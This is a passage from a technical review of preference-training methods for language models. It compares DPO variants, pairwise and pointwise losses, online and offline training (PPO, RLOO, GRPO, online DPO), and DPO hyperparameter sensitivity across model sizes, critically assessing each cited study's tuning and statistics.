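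The hyperparameter search was somewhat uneven across methods. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it used one learning rate and a fixed gamma-to-beta ratio of 0.5 for SimPO, both taken from the original paper, but four learning rates for most other methods. On the Llama models, it left out the lowest rate for DPO and IPO because their scores had been getting worse as the rate fell. On Mistral, it covered eleven values of beta for ORPO and six for DPO. These differences could easily affect rankings within the pairwise group that depend on one point, but they are unlikely to explain a five-point gap between the groups, especially as SimPO did well with less tuning.

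The best evidence that the four pointwise methods are weak because they are pointwise, and not for unrelated reasons, comes from comparisons that keep the score fixed and change only how it enters the loss. ORPO and ASFT are one such pair. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ORPO, which is pairwise, reached 28.3, and ASFT, which is pointwise, reached 20.8. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more pairs, using scores from the published methods AlphaPO and f-DPO, and tested them on mathematics. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise version led by 0.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.4 at 14 billion. With f-DPO's, it led by 0.3 and 0.9. The pairwise version did better each time, though the smallest leads are no larger than the variation between seeds.

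The amount of SFT data also affected the ranking. With 5% to 10% of the UltraChat data, the methods scored at least 95% as high as they did with the full dataset. With only 3%, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest of the eight methods with the full dataset. Using the same SFT stage for every method makes a comparison fair, but the ranking may still depend on how much data that stage uses.

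### The explanation from prompt-specific bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the split to prompt-specific bias, their term for differences in average score between prompts. A prompt's two answers may both score high or both score low, and this shared level is unrelated to which answer is better.

Suppose a model gives the preferred answer to a prompt a score of 3 and the rejected answer a 2. With beta at 1, a pairwise logistic loss depends only on the difference between the scores and equals −log σ(1), or 0.31. Lowering both scores by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, leaves that loss unchanged. The corresponding pointwise loss is −log σ(3) − log σ(−2), or 2.18, and the same shift cuts it to 0.95 without improving the ranking. So pointwise training uses some of its updates to move both scores together, and Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this takes up capacity the model could have used for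 harder pairs.

If this explanation is right, the disadvantage should be visible only at intermediate difficulty. The model has capacity for both jobs when the task is easy. If the task is very hard, it can't do much of either, and the two kinds of loss perform about equally.

They tested the idea with a tiny neural network that scored pairs of numbers, repeating each experiment with 1,000 seeds. Without bias in the data, pairwise and pointwise losses reached the same accuracy. They then added 0.9 to both scores for half of the prompts. The methods overlapped with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses did clearly better with three, and the difference disappeared with more than four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the bias from the model's scores, as the theory predicts. In the real 8-billion-parameter models, pairwise training left more of this bias than pointwise training did,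 while the results at 3 billion were mixed.

The mathematics shows that a pairwise loss gives no direct incentive to shift both scores, while a pointwise loss usually does. The link from this to the benchmark scores is weaker. Gorbatovski and colleagues had no independent measure of difficulty, so they inferred it from the model, the task and the results. They treat Llama 3B as too small for UltraFeedback but ample for Reddit summaries, and Qwen 7B, which shows no clear split between the two kinds of loss on mathematics, would also have to lie near one of the extremes. A theory used this way could fit almost any pattern across model sizes. A better test would predict where the split will appear on a new model before training it, and they name predictive power as a subject for future work. They also limit their account to offline training on fixed pairs.

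### Twenty methods on school mathematics

Li compared more methods and did much less tuning. The study used oxRL, a framework that implements 51 training algorithms with the same code for data, optimisation and evaluation, so that only the loss changes between two offline runs. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Li trained them on preference pairs built from their own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and mainly measured their accuracy on its 1,319 test problems. All the main methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. About 240 runs took 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues used more than 15,000 GPU-hours, on older chips.

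Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each method. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven alternatives scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, but none of these differences was significant after correction for 19 comparisons. With five runs per method, the test could miss a real gain of a few points, so it does not prove that the methods are equal. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 38.2%, or 11.5 points lower.

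Li describes ORPO as a method with SFT built in, which may be why it came first. In a separate comparison at the same size, plain SFT on GSM8K's own solutions scored 54.4%, more than any of the 20 preference methods. The same SFT term held ORPO back in the chat experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues. Imitating the preferred answer is useful when it correctly solves the kind of problem on the test, but may be much less useful when it is just the better of two chat replies.

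Li sees a parallel with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older technique that trains one network to generate examples, such as images, and another to tell them from real ones. Li reports that *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) compared GAN variants under controlled conditions and found that most did not significantly outperform the original, although many papers had claimed improvements. Li suggests that both fields focused on the loss function while data, scale and evaluation mattered more. The parallel is a good reason to distrust a new loss whose own paper shows only a small improvement. It is weaker evidence that the form of the loss doesn't matter, since the pairwise and pointwise versions of a single score can differ by several points.

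Li puts the effect of the loss at about 1 percentage point, but in the same study the scores for DPO, IPO and another variant, KTO, spanned 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 at 7 billion. The estimate of about 50 points for scale is also hard to compare with the others, because most of that difference existed before preference training, when scores already rose from 19.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 75.8% at 7 billion.

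### SimPO with a beta of 0.1

Li writes that the 20 methods ran with their published default settings. For SimPO, the study used a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5. A beta of 0.1 is common for DPO, but Meng and colleagues recommended 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. PyTorch's documentation gives the same range for its version of the SimPO loss, with a default of 2.0.

Li's ratio of gamma to beta was unusually high. This ratio is the gap in average log-probability at which SimPO gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of beating the rejected one. At the original ratios of 0.12 to 0.80, a typical token of the preferred answer must be 1.13 to 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected answer to reach that point. At Li's ratio of 5, it must be e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. Because a log-probability cannot be above zero, a gap of 5 is possible only if the rejected answer's average token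 probability is below 0.7%. But the pairs came from the model's own attempts, to which it would normally assign fairly high probability, so training would have to make the rejected answers very improbable just to reach the 50% point.

A small beta also makes the loss less selective. The training signal from a pair is proportional to σ(γ − β · gap), where the gap is a(y⁺) − a(y⁻). With Meng and colleagues' settings for Llama-3-Base (beta 2, gamma 1), a pair with a gap of 2 gives only 6% of the signal it gave at a gap of 0, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. With Li's settings it gives 92%, so the model keeps lowering the probability of rejected answers long after it has learned to rank the pairs correctly. Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem share many words and numbers.

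*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that a high ratio of gamma to beta does damage. Fan and colleagues used SimPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs whose two answers had similar scores. With beta held at 2, the win rate was 49.5% at a gamma of 1 (a ratio of 0.5), 46.9% at a gamma of 3 (a ratio of 1.5) and 3.2% at a gamma of 6 (a ratio of 3). On pairs with a larger difference in scores, they used a beta of 10, which lowered the ratios to between 0.1 and 0.6, and the same three gammas gave win rates between 30.2% and 31.5%. Fan and colleagues had a reason to look for weaknesses in SimPO because they were proposing a replacement for it, but a fall of more than 40 points is hard to dismiss.

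Other users have found the ratio unimportant within a normal range. *Dr. SoW* (2024), which presents a method for labelling preference data without human annotators, used betas from 10 to 18 and fixed the ratio at 0.3 because its experiments showed that the ratio had little effect. This agrees with the second set of results from Fan and colleagues. Moderate ratios may all work about equally well while extreme ones fail.

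Gorbatovski and colleagues, who also trained Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, provide the closest check on Li's shared beta of 0.1. For SimPO, they tried betas from 0.1 to 20, and 20 worked best at both 7 and 14 billion parameters, with ratios of 0.8 and 0.05 respectively. For DPO at 7 billion, the best beta was 0.1. If those values carry over to Li's smaller models, the shared beta was about right for DPO and 200 times too small for SimPO.

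Li's result therefore shows only that SimPO with a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5 did much worse than DPO on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters. Li did not report a run with SimPO's published recipe, so we don't know whether it would have closed the gap. Li argues that separate tuning would be unlikely to change the overall conclusion, because no variant won. That may hold for the methods that scored close to DPO, but the study reports a significant difference only for SimPO, whose settings were the furthest from those recommended.

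### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li's most striking result is that the ranking reversed with model size. Only the two smallest sizes had all eight algorithms. At 7 billion parameters Li ran five, none of them reinforcement learning methods. These were the accuracies in per cent, with SGRPO, the best of the reinforcement learning methods, for comparison:

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, flexible |
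|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 | not run | not run |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranked last among the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters under both strict and flexible marking. At 7 billion it ranked first under strict marking, which counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. Under flexible marking, which looks for the number wherever the model wrote it, SimPO ranked fourth, 4.0 points behind DPO in first place. Its rise from last to first therefore depends on how the test treats format.

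SimPO's strict score was higher than its flexible one, which seems odd. This may be because a flexible marker can pick up the wrong number when a model keeps writing after its answer. Li takes the difference as a sign that SimPO taught the model to format its answers well, and suggests that format explains the reversal. If so, the result reflects answer format more than mathematical reasoning.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also found DPO ahead in a similar comparison. Their tuned Qwen 7B models scored 83.0% on GSM8K with DPO and 78.9% with SimPO. This 4.1-point gap is almost the same as Li's under flexible marking, but the match may be a coincidence because the two set-ups differ in their starting models, training data and decoding. Neither result supports SimPO as the best method at that size.

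Format had an even larger effect at 3 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under flexible marking. DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%, and SFT and SimPO also lowered the flexible score by about 20 points. DPO and SFT counted as improvements on the headline measure, although all three trained models gave the correct number less often than the untrained model.

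Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In the main comparison, Li trained all the weights of the smaller models. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters. SFT's score changed by 0.3 points, DPO's by 1.6 and SimPO's not at all. Li concluded that size had caused the reversal. But LoRA could still matter at 7 billion, because Li lacked the resources to run full training at that size, and the LoRA check used the size at which answer format had distorted the strict scores most.

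Some of the reversal remains without SimPO. Among the other four offline methods, SFT went from first to last and DPO from last to first, under both marking rules. This is reasonable evidence that a ranking on a small model can mislead someone who plans to train a larger one. But it comes from a single model family, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already solved three quarters of the problems before training. SFT may have done poorly on that model because it had little left to learn from the solutions it imitated.

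### How much the spread on MATH means

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO and SimPO scored 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, all five methods Li tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

SimPO's settings also affect this result. Without SimPO, the spread on GSM8K falls by more than half, to 8.9 points, while the spread on MATH stays at 0.54. The GSM8K spread is then about 17 times the MATH spread, which is still a large difference but smaller than the 36-fold one Li reports. The ranking on MATH means very little, because a score of 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points. SimPO's move from last place to second on MATH could easily be chance.

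The small spread may also be due more to the training than to the methods. On three tests of general reasoning, all six trained models that Li evaluated at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. Brief training on school mathematics at a low learning rate had barely changed the models outside that subject, so the choice of loss could make little difference there. The Llama models, by contrast, were trained for chat on a broad dataset, and the split between pairwise and pointwise losses appeared on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, whose prompts were not in the training data.

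### Where the two studies agree and clash

Both studies support using DPO as the default among losses of its kind. Neither showed a clear and general advantage for any variant over DPO, whether the methods were tuned thoroughly on chat data or run at fixed settings on school mathematics. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either study alone because their weaknesses differ. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned thoroughly but relied heavily on LLM judges for the chat results, while Li compared more methods on problems with checkable answers but did hardly any tuning.

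The two studies disagree about whether the form of the loss matters. Li grouped the 20 methods by how they change DPO and found that no group did consistently better. Cal-DPO, one of the pointwise methods, scored 2.4 points above DPO. But Li ran that comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, and Gorbatovski and colleagues also found little or no gap between pointwise and other methods at 3 billion. The two results are compatible if the gap appears only in larger models or on particular tasks. Li's 7-billion-parameter runs don't settle the question, because they included none of the four pointwise methods from the other study.

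The disagreement about model size is harder to resolve. Li found that the ranking of DPO and SimPO reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a tuned SimPO had the lowest average of the four pairwise methods on mathematics at both 7 and 14 billion, but was slightly ahead of DPO on chat with Llama 8B. The obvious next experiment is to repeat Li's comparison with SimPO's beta at 2 or higher, mark the answers both ways, and check whether the ranking still reverses.

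## Comparing reinforcement learning with direct methods

The DPO variants that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared all learn from a fixed set of answers, while PPO has the model write new ones throughout training. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether skipping this step makes DPO worse. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO slightly better than PPO at summarising Reddit posts. Later teams found PPO far worse than DPO, clearly better, or better by less than a point. Much of the disagreement comes from comparisons that changed both the loss and the source of the answers.

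### REINFORCE as a simpler rival to PPO

PPO treats each token as a separate decision. The reward arrives only when the answer is complete, so PPO trains an extra network to estimate the final score from a partial answer. It also clips large updates to keep training stable. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that a language model doesn't need these features after SFT, because it is already competent and destructive updates are rare. In their runs, clipping occurred less than 5% of the time, and removing it made training no worse.

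They went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole answer as one decision. Each update follows

(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here R is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, b is a baseline, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the answer more probable. Answers that score above the baseline become more probable, and the others become less probable. In the basic version, b is the average of past rewards. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and a weight (R − b) of +4, while the first has a baseline of 3.67 and a weight of −2.67.

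Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries and on HH, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between more and less helpful or harmless replies. GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers. These were the win rates in per cent:

| Method | Training answers | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | Online | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
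| REINFORCE with baseline | Online | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | Online | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | Offline | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat DPO by 2.2 to 11.3 points and PPO by 10.3 to 32.1 points. Plain REINFORCE also beat PPO every time, but it lost to DPO on HH with both models.

PPO's score of 32.0 looks more like the result of a failed run than a fair measure of the algorithm. The PPO model's replies on HH averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, and the judge chose the more helpful reply with no correction for length. When a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied with one short sentence, while the DPO model wrote a repetitive paragraph. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. They describe no search for DPO, so its scores may be too low as well.

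### PPO ahead on the same dataset

Two months later, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite result on HH. GPT-4 compared replies from Llama 2 7B models trained with each method on 100 prompts. It preferred PPO's reply on 42 and DPO's on 30, and called the other 28 ties. Human raters favoured PPO by 45 to 29. Chance could fairly easily produce a split of 42 to 30, but a reward model not used in training also scored PPO higher, at 0.718 to 0.611.

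Xu and colleagues attributed PPO's poor reputation to weak implementations. They added three things to a basic version: rescaling of the reward signal within each batch, much larger batches, and a reference model that slowly follows the model in training. The additions made a huge difference on APPS, a set of programming problems. The figures below are for Code Llama 34B on the introductory problems, and count a problem as solved if any of five attempts passes the tests:

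| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 |
| PPO with all three additions | 44.4 |

With the basic version, Xu and colleagues would have found DPO ahead by 16 points. With the full version, PPO led by 10.

However, this does not explain the disagreement over HH, where the additions raised PPO's reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so even the basic version was well ahead of DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues also used larger batches for Llama than Xu and colleagues. Among other differences in the PPO runs, Xu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and made more passes over the data. Neither set of experiments can show which difference mattered.

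Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. For the main results, they fixed DPO's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and its beta at 0.1 and searched only over batch size, although trying two other betas in a separate check made little difference. On CodeContest, a harder programming dataset, their DPO model solved nothing and wrote meaningless fragments of code, while the SFT model scored 15.2% and PPO reached 22.4%. The fall from 15.2% to zero suggests that DPO training had broken down, so the result is little evidence of how well DPO would do with settings that suited the task.

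Xu and colleagues also ran an iterative form of DPO, in which the model generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and training resumes on the new pairs. On a safety dataset, starting from the same SFT model, ordinary DPO gave safe replies 71.8% of the time. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.6%. Training on new answers therefore closed the safety gap without any change to the loss. The resulting model was still less helpful than the PPO model, with a helpfulness score of −2.96 compared with +4.47.

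### Fourteen datasets and eleven benchmarks

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used a much broader set of tests. They started from Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters and averaged results over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They first trained the model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. They then chose five of these and trained it with PPO as well, using the same labelled pairs to build PPO's reward model. The overall averages were:

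| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. On HH, where the two earlier teams had found large gaps in opposite directions, the methods scored almost the same.

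The average combines gains and losses. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 better at reasoning, perhaps because it made models more likely to write out their steps, but it was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena data, which made both models less safe. Their safety score was 91.8 before training and fell to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, so a team that used only that benchmark would have reported a lead about five times as large as the overall average.

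Ivison and colleagues found that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the quality of the reward model, and the prompts that PPO uses to generate answers. The evidence for putting data first is strong. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, it still ranged from 56.2 to 61.0.

The next two factors, the choice of algorithm and the size of the reward model, are harder to rank. PPO's average lead was 0.7 points, and replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one added 0.6 points on UltraFeedback. The larger reward model helped much more with school mathematics, raising the score from 53 to 58. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix slightly lowered the overall average.

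The ranking also reflects a difference in training data. Ivison and colleagues point out that PPO learned from answers the current model had just written, while DPO learned from answers written in advance. Some of PPO's 0.7-point lead may therefore come from the newly written answers, and the experiments cannot separate this effect from that of the algorithm.

### Twenty-seven settings for each algorithm

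Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared many algorithms, giving each the same amount of tuning. They started from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and tried three values for each of three hyperparameters, or 27 settings per algorithm. For every algorithm they tuned the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and a third hyperparameter that depended on the method, such as the sampling temperature for PPO. They chose the ranges after talking to the methods' designers.

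Spangher and colleagues tested every algorithm in three ways: on Reddit summaries with a 2-billion-parameter reward model, on the same summaries with a rule that rewards overlap with a human-written summary and penalises length, and on HH with a reward model. They used more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. They give the number of algorithms as seventeen in the abstract, but list sixteen in the introduction and report win rates for eighteen.

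They picked the best runs by reward and word overlap, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare each one with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are the win rates for PPO and the methods they recommend, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Summaries | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
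| PPO | 58 | 59 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) resembles RLOO, but compares each answer with the average reward of its whole group. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several answers.

Spangher and colleagues describe IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as consistently the best. This overstates IPO's results, since its 51% on HH means it did no better than the model before training. Best-of-N cloning did no better than PPO on HH. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline did well on both tasks, and they led PPO by about 10 points or more on summaries, which is reasonable evidence against PPO in this setting.

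The ranking of the top methods means little. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that was always better would win only about 70% of comparisons, so strong methods would be hard to tell apart.

Some methods may also have been tuned better than others, despite equal budgets. The best learning rate was often 10⁻⁷, the lowest in the search, so a lower one might have worked better. Some winning rates were 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not among the three values Spangher and colleagues say they searched. They also list a best beta of 0 for DPO on summaries. In the usual DPO loss, a beta of 0 would make the loss constant and the model would learn nothing, so beta must mean something else in their code.

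### Different things under the name of DPO

Spangher and colleagues mention in one sentence that their DPO is online, which changes how their result bears on the earlier dispute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure for online DPO:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
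4. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but brings back the reward model and the generation of new responses during training, which DPO was meant to avoid. If online DPO beats PPO, that therefore doesn't show that a fixed dataset is enough.

| Study | Models | Meaning of "DPO" | Tuning | Tasks | Winner |
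|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, Llama 7B | Offline | Two learning rates for PPO, three for RLOO, no search described for DPO | Summaries, HH | RLOO; DPO beat PPO on HH |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama and Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B to 34B | Offline, with a separate iterative version | Mainly batch size for DPO; several added techniques for PPO | HH, safety, programming | PPO in most tests |
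| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | Offline | KL penalty for PPO | 11 benchmarks | PPO, by 0.7 points on average |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Online | 27 settings for each algorithm | Summaries, HH | GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline |

The studies also used different reward signals. Spangher and colleagues used a reward model with 2 billion parameters, Ivison and colleagues used models with 13 and 70 billion, and Xu and colleagues replaced the reward model with automatic tests for the programming tasks. A poor reward model directly harms PPO and online DPO but has no effect on offline DPO, so the quality of the reward model can determine which method performs better.

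"Offline" also has more than one meaning. The answers may come from other models, as in UltraFeedback, or the starting model may write them all just before training, as in SimPO's Instruct settings. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents the second approach as a compromise, because fully online training needs a person or reward model to judge answers throughout training.

### Changing the answers but not the loss

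To separate the two effects, researchers can keep the loss fixed and change only where the answers come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) did this with the IPO loss and T5 language models of 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and labelled the original pairs of answers. The offline version trained directly on these labelled pairs, while the online version used them to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new answers during training.

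Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and it usually did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain it, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, betas and training lengths for the offline version and only one configuration for the online version. However, the online configuration came from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summaries.

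They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model offline on the same pairs in random order. This closed most of the gap on the chat data but little of it on the other three datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The answers seem to help most when they resemble what the model would write at that point in training, but they don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

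Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, brought the loss back into the comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates passed before the model that writes the answers was replaced by the latest version. They also ran GRPO fully online with the same rewards. One set of models trained on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and another on chat prompts with a reward model. The scores in per cent were:

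| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO scored 5.0 points higher than offline DPO on Math500 and 29.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO scored 0.6 and 7.9 points lower than online DPO on the same benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, online DPO led GRPO by 3.7 points with one judge and trailed it by 3.9 with the other. The responses in the offline pairs came from the starting model, so the gain from online training cannot be due to replacing other models' text with the model's own.

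The experiment does not fully separate the effect of online data from the effect of the loss. In the mathematics runs, online DPO updated its reference model while offline DPO kept it fixed, and GRPO used a much smaller KL weight. The experiment did not include offline GRPO, so it cannot show whether the loss matters more when the answers are fixed. The standard errors for mathematics are based on repeated answers from each finished model and exclude variation between training runs. Still, the chat runs kept DPO's reference model and other listed settings the same, and had the largest gain from online data.

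### The finding that survives

Every team that trained models both online and offline, from Ahmadian and colleagues to Lanchantin and colleagues, found that its best online method beat the offline methods it tested overall. Offline DPO lost to RLOO in one study, to PPO in two, and to online DPO in another. Tang and colleagues, who did not train DPO, found that online IPO beat offline IPO. The result held for models from 770 million to 34 billion parameters and with several kinds of judge. Li's best method on school mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters was also online.

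Neither claim in the original dispute has held up as well. PPO did worse than DPO on HH in one study and better in another, and its programming results depended heavily on implementation. The case against DPO's loss function is also weak, since DPO performed about as well as GRPO in both studies that ran the two online. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that many papers that favour online learning still recommend an online or iterative form of DPO.

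Training on online answers does not guarantee an improvement. In the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO did worse than SFT at all three model sizes. The starting model often failed to write a single correct program, so the researchers took the preferred answer from the dataset. In many pairs, the model had therefore written only the rejected answer.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had mixed results even on chat in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They re-implemented an iterative form of DPO that adds a stronger model's answers to the candidates. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 31.7% to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as both teacher and judge. Their ordinary online DPO baseline ended below the model it started from, but they had searched only its learning rate. They sensibly drew no conclusion about online DPO from that run,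 though another team could easily have reported it as a 14-point win for the new method.

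## Varying hyperparameters and model size

Tsai and colleagues' online DPO baseline scored below its starting model, and ordinary DPO can do the same if the learning rate or beta is wrong. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues measured how much these two hyperparameters matter and whether good values carry over to other models and datasets. Their DPO runs and evaluations took about 11,849 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Within each set of runs, they changed only the learning rate and beta, so any difference in scores comes from those two values or from chance.

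### The cost of a bad setting

Mahadik and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. After SFT, they trained each model for one pass over about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, an open preference dataset. They used the same nine settings for every model, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They also tried one to nine extra settings on each Qwen3 model.

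The team scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which an LLM judge compares answers: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating. The other seven are static, with fixed questions and automatic marking, and cover areas such as mathematics, common sense and truthfulness.

Elo ratings come from chess. They use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

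P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. This gap was larger than DPO's gain over the SFT model, which was 176 points, or a win probability of about 73%. If the best setting produced that gain, the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and would win only a third of comparisons with it.

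DPO is not always this sensitive. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing the learning rate or beta made only a modest difference when training a model to recognise paraphrases. In that task the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one, so there was much less room for variation than in open-ended chat.

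### The best setting at each size

These were the best learning rates and betas for the Qwen3 models, with "edge" marking a learning rate at the end of the range tried:

| Model | All eleven benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (edge), 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (edge), 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ (edge), 0.01 |
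| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (edge), 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (edge), 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (edge), 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (edge), 0.02 |

Across all eleven benchmarks combined, the best learning rate rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then fell by a factor of 20 above that size. *Tulu 3* (2024), an older recipe for larger models, also used a lower learning rate at 70 billion parameters (2 × 10⁻⁷) than at 8 billion (5 × 10⁻⁷).

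The table doesn't locate the true best values. The learning rate is at the edge of its range in seven of the fifteen cells, and beta is at the edge in thirteen, nearly always at 0.01. A beta below 0.01 might have worked better.

### Moving a setting to another model

To measure the cost of reusing a setting, Mahadik and colleagues first put the benchmarks on a common scale. From each score they subtracted the benchmark's mean across settings and divided by its standard deviation, then averaged over benchmarks. The normalised regret of a setting is

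regret = (best average − this setting's average) / (best average − worst average)

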